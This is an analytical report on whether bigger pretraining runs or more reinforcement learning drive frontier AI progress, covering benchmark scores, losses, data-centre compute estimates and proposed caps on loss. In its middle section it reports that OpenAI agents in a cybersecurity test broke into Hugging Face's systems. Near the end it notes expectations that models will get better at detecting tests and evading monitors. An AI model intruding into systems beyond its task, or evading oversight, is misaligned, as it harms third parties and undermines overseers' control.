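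GPT-5.5 lets us roughly check how much a better base model helps. thezvi thinks its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, and its score of 158.7 is close to the 159 estimated for a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the index and OpenAI had another year to improve its RL. Still, it supports the idea that GPT-4.5 disappointed mainly because OpenAI never used RL to train it to reason.

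Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May 2026. Twelve days later its Fable 5, from a larger class of model, scored 162.5. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead". He was defending the delay as a sacrifice for safety, so he had reason to make the lead sound large.

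In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the scores of Anthropic's models that METR had charted, and found that they fit a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay expected this pattern before making the graphs, and attributes the steeper trend to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. If so, a larger base model sped up progress partly by helping researchers, a benefit that neither view takes into account.

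The larger bases did not change the pace of the frontier much. Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the version of GPT-5.2 that thinks longest, the best score rose by 8.0 points in 239 days, or about 12 a year. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5 it rose by 7.4 points in 180 days, or about 15 a year. Given the uncertainty in each score, the two rates could be the same, and Epoch AI fits a single straight line through the whole period. This pace is consistent with the necessity view, if new bases kept progress from slowing as RL gains faded, and with the substitution view, if progress would have continued without them.

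### Did developers return to larger runs?

GPT-6 probably used at least as much compute as GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI forecast, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Suleyman's remark to his staff implies that the base of GPT-5.6 Sol already took about as much compute as GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came later, with a new version number and presumably more RL, and OpenAI attributes the fall in its loss in 2026 partly to compute.

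gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used its spare compute in several successively larger runs. This would explain the break that Cotra and Denain found in February 2026 without any help from AI in research. The timing is plausible, because five or six months separate GPT-5.5 from the later base behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. But gw offers the account as a hypothesis to beat, and gives no compute figure for any of the runs.

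Anthropic's releases, by contrast, suggest that a developer can advance the frontier without exceeding the largest past training run. According to McCandlish, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, under half the usual estimate for GPT-4.5, though Anthropic's own runs may have grown.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of a base model that improved without becoming the largest. Its loss is slightly lower than Mythos Preview's, although IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ranks it below the Fable class in size. Over five months, better data and methods more than made up for the smaller size. The improvement counts somewhat against the substitution view because it came from newer pretraining, but it did not require a larger model.

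Reviewers' preferences do not follow the losses closely either. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using Opus 5.5. This is one reviewer's judgement, and the models come from different companies, but it illustrates that later training decides much of what customers notice.

### How soon smaller models catch up

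A larger model has usually given its developer only a short lead. Opus 5, which is half the price of the larger Fable 5, scored 161.6 in July 2026, 45 days after Fable 5 scored 162.5. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 51 and Fable 5 at 50 on its own index. The updated Fable 5.1 then tied with GPT-6 Astra for the lead at 53.

Google's small models have followed its large ones nearly as closely. Gemini 3 Flash came within 1.3 points of Gemini 3 Pro a month later, and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched Gemini 3.1 Pro after three months. The July 2026 version of DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, scored 154.4, five points more than the larger V4 Pro had scored in April. The August version of V4 Pro scored 155.2, less than a point above V4 Flash.

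If the small models in these cases caught up because they were distilled from larger ones, as Google says its own were, their quick progress is evidence that large runs are useful. Otherwise, these cases seem to favour the substitution view, since a developer with a good small model appears to have little need for a large one.

A small model can also match a large one on an index made mostly of reasoning and coding tasks while correctly answering far fewer questions about rare facts.

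Having more total parameters is clearly not enough to put a model ahead. Qwen3.8, an open model from Alibaba with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones, scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.3 Flash, whose name suggests it is the smaller version of GLM-5.3, scored 42. Open models are useful for this comparison because anyone can count their parameters, but their developers seldom publish how much compute they used for RL.

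### A reading of OpenAI's release sequence

The most detailed attempt to separate bases from RL at OpenAI is a forum commenter's inference from prices, knowledge cutoffs (the date at which a model's training data ends) and release order. The facts it starts from are these:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Knowledge cutoff | Inferred base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 / $10 | September 2024 | GPT-4o's, from 2024 |
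| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | August 2025 | New and somewhat larger |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | $1.75 / $14 | August 2025 | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | August 2025 | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | December 2025 | New and much larger |

The commenter argues that OpenAI first releases a new base with only enough RL to pass the previous model, then adds RL over several releases until the old base is almost as good as the next one with little RL. On this account, customers see steady small improvements even though the bases differ greatly. The scores are consistent with this, as GPT-5.4 reached 156.5 with a mature base and GPT-5.5 passed it by only 2.2 points.

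Another commenter tested the idea by asking models about people's deaths and plotting accuracy against the date of death. Models that share a base should have similar curves. The curves for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 resembled GPT-4o's, while GPT-5.2's was different. GPT-5.2 also did unusually badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025, perhaps because of a training problem or because it tended to assume that the current date was earlier than it was.

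OpenAI's published losses conflict with parts of this reading. They began to improve again only with GPT-5.3, whereas the commenter says the new base arrived with GPT-5.2 and that GPT-5.3 Codex uses the same one. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI repaired or extended the pretraining of GPT-5.2's base before the next release.

Soon after GPT-5.5's launch, the commenter also predicted that GPT-5.6 would have the same base with more RL. GPT-5.6 Sol did score 2.4 points more than GPT-5.5 eleven weeks later. But GPT-5.5's loss is close to GPT-4.5's 0.876, and Suleyman placed GPT-5.6 Sol's base in the same range as Microsoft's 0.819. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had probably pretrained a new base or trained the old one much further. The commenter's reading is a useful hypothesis about how developers stage their releases, but prices and cutoffs are evidently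 not enough to identify each base.

### What undisclosed compute hides

No developer has published the pretraining and RL compute of any closed model in the table, and every verdict there could change if one did. Even if Opus 5.5 stayed under McCandlish's threshold, for example, its run could have been smaller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which would be strong evidence against the need for scale-ups, or nearly five times as large, which would make it a scale-up.

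The indirect evidence used in place of compute figures is all weak. Price also reflects profit margin and other features. The commenter's own interpretation is that GPT-5.4 cost more than GPT-5.2 because it accepted longer inputs, and that the base model did not change. A later knowledge cutoff can come from a short period of extra training on recent text. A lower loss can come from better data, and a new version number can be a marketing decision.

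Developers also choose when to release models. 机器之心 lists three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. Mythos existed by February, months before customers could buy Fable 5. Fable 5's score was on Epoch AI's trend line in June, but it would have been about five points above the line in February. Anthropic probably improved the model in the meantime, so the true jump was smaller. If OpenAI stages its releases, as the forum commenter believes, similar jumps are missing from its public scores, and the steady rise of the index partly reflects when companies release models.

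## What does each view expect of the next training runs?

The chip shortage that Josh You of Epoch AI thought partly explained the pause in pretraining growth had eased by the end of 2026. The largest AI data centres can now complete a pretraining run many times the size of GPT-4.5's. If the necessity view is right, developers will do such runs, and those that don't will fall behind. If the substitution view is right, a developer can use nearly all the new chips for RL and for serving customers without falling behind.

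### What the new data centres could train

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them, and measures their computing power in H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of its method note, defines one equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs about half as many, or 10^15, which is the figure used in the earlier estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

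Three months is about 7.8 million seconds. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% efficiency for three months, it would complete:

1.02 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 13 times Trevor Chow's estimate for GPT-4.5. The table repeats the calculation for the five largest sites operating as of 30 November 2026 and for three that Epoch AI projected in June.

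| Site and users | Status | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic) | Operating | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | Operating | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | Operating | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Operating | 676 MW | 0.77 million | 2.4 × 10^27 |
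| Fairwater Atlanta (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Operating | 636 MW | 0.77 million | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | no figure | 2.0 million | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids (user not listed) | November 2027 | no figure | 3.5 million | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 1,632 MW when complete | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Even the smallest operating site in the table could complete a run nearly ten times the size of GPT-4.5's. Abilene could finish 10^27 FLOP, a scale that You did not expect before 2027, in about four weeks. These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Also, nobody has shown publicly that a single run can keep a million H100-equivalents busy.

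The sites are still growing. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, and Anthropic's New Carlisle site should nearly double to 1,925 MW that year. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued to January 2028, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents, but Hyperion would have 3.7 million. Growth would therefore slow somewhat unless developers add to the projects that Epoch AI tracks.

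None of this shows how companies will use the chips. Epoch AI notes that they may use the same site for experiments, training and serving customers, and that one run need not fill it. Three companies share Colossus 2. A developer could repeat GPT-4.5's training run in three months on 8% of Abilene and use the rest for RL and serving customers.

Data and memory are also reasons not to give a whole site to pretraining. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP would produce a model with about 5 trillion active parameters, trained on about 100 trillion tokens. Meta's training mixture for Llama 4 had a little over 30 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek V3's ratio of total to active parameters, each copy of the model would take up nearly 100 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or about seven GB200 racks.

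In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov, a forum writer who follows AI hardware, writes that OpenAI would need Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks to serve models as large as 2026 pretraining compute calls for. Nvidia has announced the racks for 2027, but he expects companies to install most of them only in 2029. He thinks Google and Anthropic can serve such models sooner, on Google's chips. So even if the necessity view is right about what a larger base model would add, OpenAI could still have good reason to wait.

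### Runs that developers have announced or that others have reported

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, a Vietnamese news report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the chips were Grace Blackwells. If each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them running for a month at 40% efficiency would supply 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.5 used. Three months would supply three times that. OpenAI has not said how long the chips ran or how much of the work was RL.

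Huang added that 400,000 more GPUs were coming next, but gave no date or purpose for them (박, 2026, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*). At 2.5 H100s each, they would total a million H100-equivalents. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for all of Abilene, so he may have meant chips already in the table.

The largest run OpenAI has discussed publicly was for RL. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the run had restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It described the larger runs that OpenAI had held back as RL for future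 versions of Astra.

That plan fits more naturally with the view that RL substitutes for pretraining, since OpenAI was putting a very large amount of compute into improving a model it already had. But OpenAI called the run its largest for RL, so a pretraining run could still be larger. The plan also fits the view that the two stages are complements, because a developer with a new base model has the most to gain from RL on it.

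The incident also increased the compute that RL requires. OpenAI now monitors every RL run that uses tools on its stronger models, which takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If generating rollouts takes half of a run's chip time, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. Pretraining needs no such monitoring because the model predicts text without taking actions.

Anthropic, by contrast, has delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model until January and is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, which Anthropic will extend if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call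 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He would have little reason to say so if reinforcement learning on existing base models could easily fill the gap. However, he benefits from making the sacrifice sound large, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the original or the new start date. He also did not say whether the run would be larger than its predecessors.

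The only report of a much larger base model at OpenAI comes from Leo, a leaker who posts as @synthwavedd. He claimed that OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel, a model with more than 10 trillion total parameters, and expected it to serve as the base for the models after GPT-6. The Russian technology site iXBT repeated the claim in *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров*. iXBT notes that Leo had correctly reported some release delays in advance, but it cites no second source, and OpenAI has not confirmed that Bel exists.

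Even if the leak is accurate, it doesn't establish a scale-up. If Bel has Microsoft's ratio of 35 total parameters to each active one, it would have about 290 billion active parameters. Training it on 100 trillion tokens would then take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Chow's estimate for GPT-4.5. With a ratio of 8, training would take 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, three times that estimate.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

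Among those who think new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary, Jakub Pachocki has given the most specific forecast. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.732 for the company's best model in November 2026. The table gives estimated dates for reaching that range, based on METR's two fitted rates, and the multiples of compute required if OpenAI changes nothing else.

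| Assumption | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| Loss falls at the 2022–2025 rate | May 2028 | April 2029 |
| More compute only, by the 2020 scaling law | 2.4 times the compute | 4.4 times |
| More compute only, at GPT-4.5's rate of improvement | 9 times | 34 times |

If the November model used about as much compute as GPT-4.5, Abilene could supply a ninefold increase in three months, but a 34-fold increase would need a site on the scale of Cedar Rapids or Hyperion. Better algorithms would reduce both figures. Customers would probably have to wait longer than the dates suggest, because the dates are for base models.

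Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. His forecast is therefore hard to refute, since some impressive new ability will probably appear in 2027 whatever the loss is. A better test would be whether a model with a loss of 0.70 has an ability that heavy RL on an older base fails to reproduce.

He forecasts that AI will drive advances in pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027, by analogy with his company's sudden results in mathematics. He thinks deep learning research could change as quickly, because researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He concedes that deep learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. That is a serious limit, because an idea for a better training method is of little use until someone has tested it, which takes compute. Even if he is right, his forecast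 is a stronger reason to expect better pretraining than larger runs.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis also expected faster progress. It described developers as "laser focused" on scaling RL, but thought OpenAI had fixed its pretraining and would now gain from both stages. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that training compute would start growing again is compatible with either view.

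Toby Ord's argument implies that progress will slow. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he wrote that developers had "downplayed the ending of the remarkable era of pre-training scaling". He also expected RL to become too expensive to scale, so he saw no cheap way to keep up the earlier pace. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by September 2026, but developers had pretrained new base models by then. Ord's forecast is therefore most relevant to a developer that stops improving its base model.

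Suppose a developer has already used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP each on pretraining and RL, and then gets three months of Abilene, enough to make either run 13 times larger. At Ord's rate, tripling pretraining is worth a 27-fold increase in RL, so 13 times as much RL would help only as much as 2.4 times as much pretraining. At Epoch AI's 2025 rate, it would help at least as much as 13 times as much pretraining. Epoch AI's rate probably overstates the gains from RL now that RL budgets are large, and Ord's may understate them. Whether the developer should use Abilene for pretraining or RL depends mostly on which estimate is closer to the truth.

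### A cap on loss as a test of the two views

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He gave a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning as an example of sufficient progress. He expects current alignment checks to work less well on models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and expects those models to be better at noticing when they are being tested.

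The cap would apply to the quality of a base model, however that quality was achieved. The proposal therefore tests whether progress requires better base models, but it provides little evidence about whether pretraining runs have to grow.

Jared Kaplan objected that loss leaves out RL, that developers could manipulate it, and that a cap on pretraining alone would push them towards riskier RL. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he pointed out that a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

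OpenAI progressed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss, which is close to a trial of such a cap. A limit of 0.89 would hardly have slowed the company. This strongly supports Kaplan's argument, but the result would be harder to repeat, because OpenAI started when RL used very little compute. Under a new cap at 0.70, developers would start with large RL budgets, and multiplying them would take more compute.

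Anthropic's delay is in some tension with Kaplan's argument, since a company that postpones pretraining to slow its next generation of models must expect RL to make up for only part of the delay. The two positions are compatible if RL can replace pretraining for a while but not indefinitely, and if a few months matter commercially. Anthropic also moved some of its RL staff to safety work, which limits how much it can use RL to compensate.

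thezvi replied that loss misses at least half the picture but is still a useful measure. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, doubted that loss was exactly the right basis for a limit but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from getting more out of the same compute. The Hindustan Times questioned whether rivals, including developers of open models, would accept a shared cap.

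On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. A limit on a finished model's ability would cover gains from both RL and pretraining, so it would not give developers the same reason to switch between them.

Kaplan would track models' ability after training, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to IT之家, he also wants developers to wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

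### Signs to watch

The table lists events that outsiders could observe in 2027 and 2028 and how each side would probably interpret them. Some would be observable only if developers disclosed more than they do now, especially the compute used for each stage of training.

| Sign | Necessity view | Substitution view |
|---|---|---|
| A developer confirms a pretraining run above 10^27 FLOP, and its model leads for more than a few months | The larger base made the difference | Rivals can catch up with more RL on smaller bases |
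| A record-setting model turns out to have a base more than a year old | The old base still had unused potential, which will run out | RL can keep replacing pretraining growth |
| A model with a loss near 0.70 gains an ability that heavy RL on older bases has not produced | New abilities come from better pretraining | Better tasks or more RL should eventually produce it on an older base |
| Loss keeps falling while training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP | Better pretraining is still necessary, though larger runs may not be | Developers can improve without scale-ups |
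| Gains shrink over several releases on one base | RL is close to its ceiling on that base | The developer ran short of good tasks or moved its researchers elsewhere |
| Anthropic's existing bases keep it level with its rivals through mid-2027 | A few months are too short for the ceiling to show | The delayed base was not urgent |
| Index gains fall well below 14 points a year while pretraining compute stays flat | Pretraining has to grow again | RL needs better methods and tasks |
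| Developers accept a cap on loss, and scores keep rising for two years | RL is using up what the capped bases can offer | Kaplan was right that RL gets around the cap |
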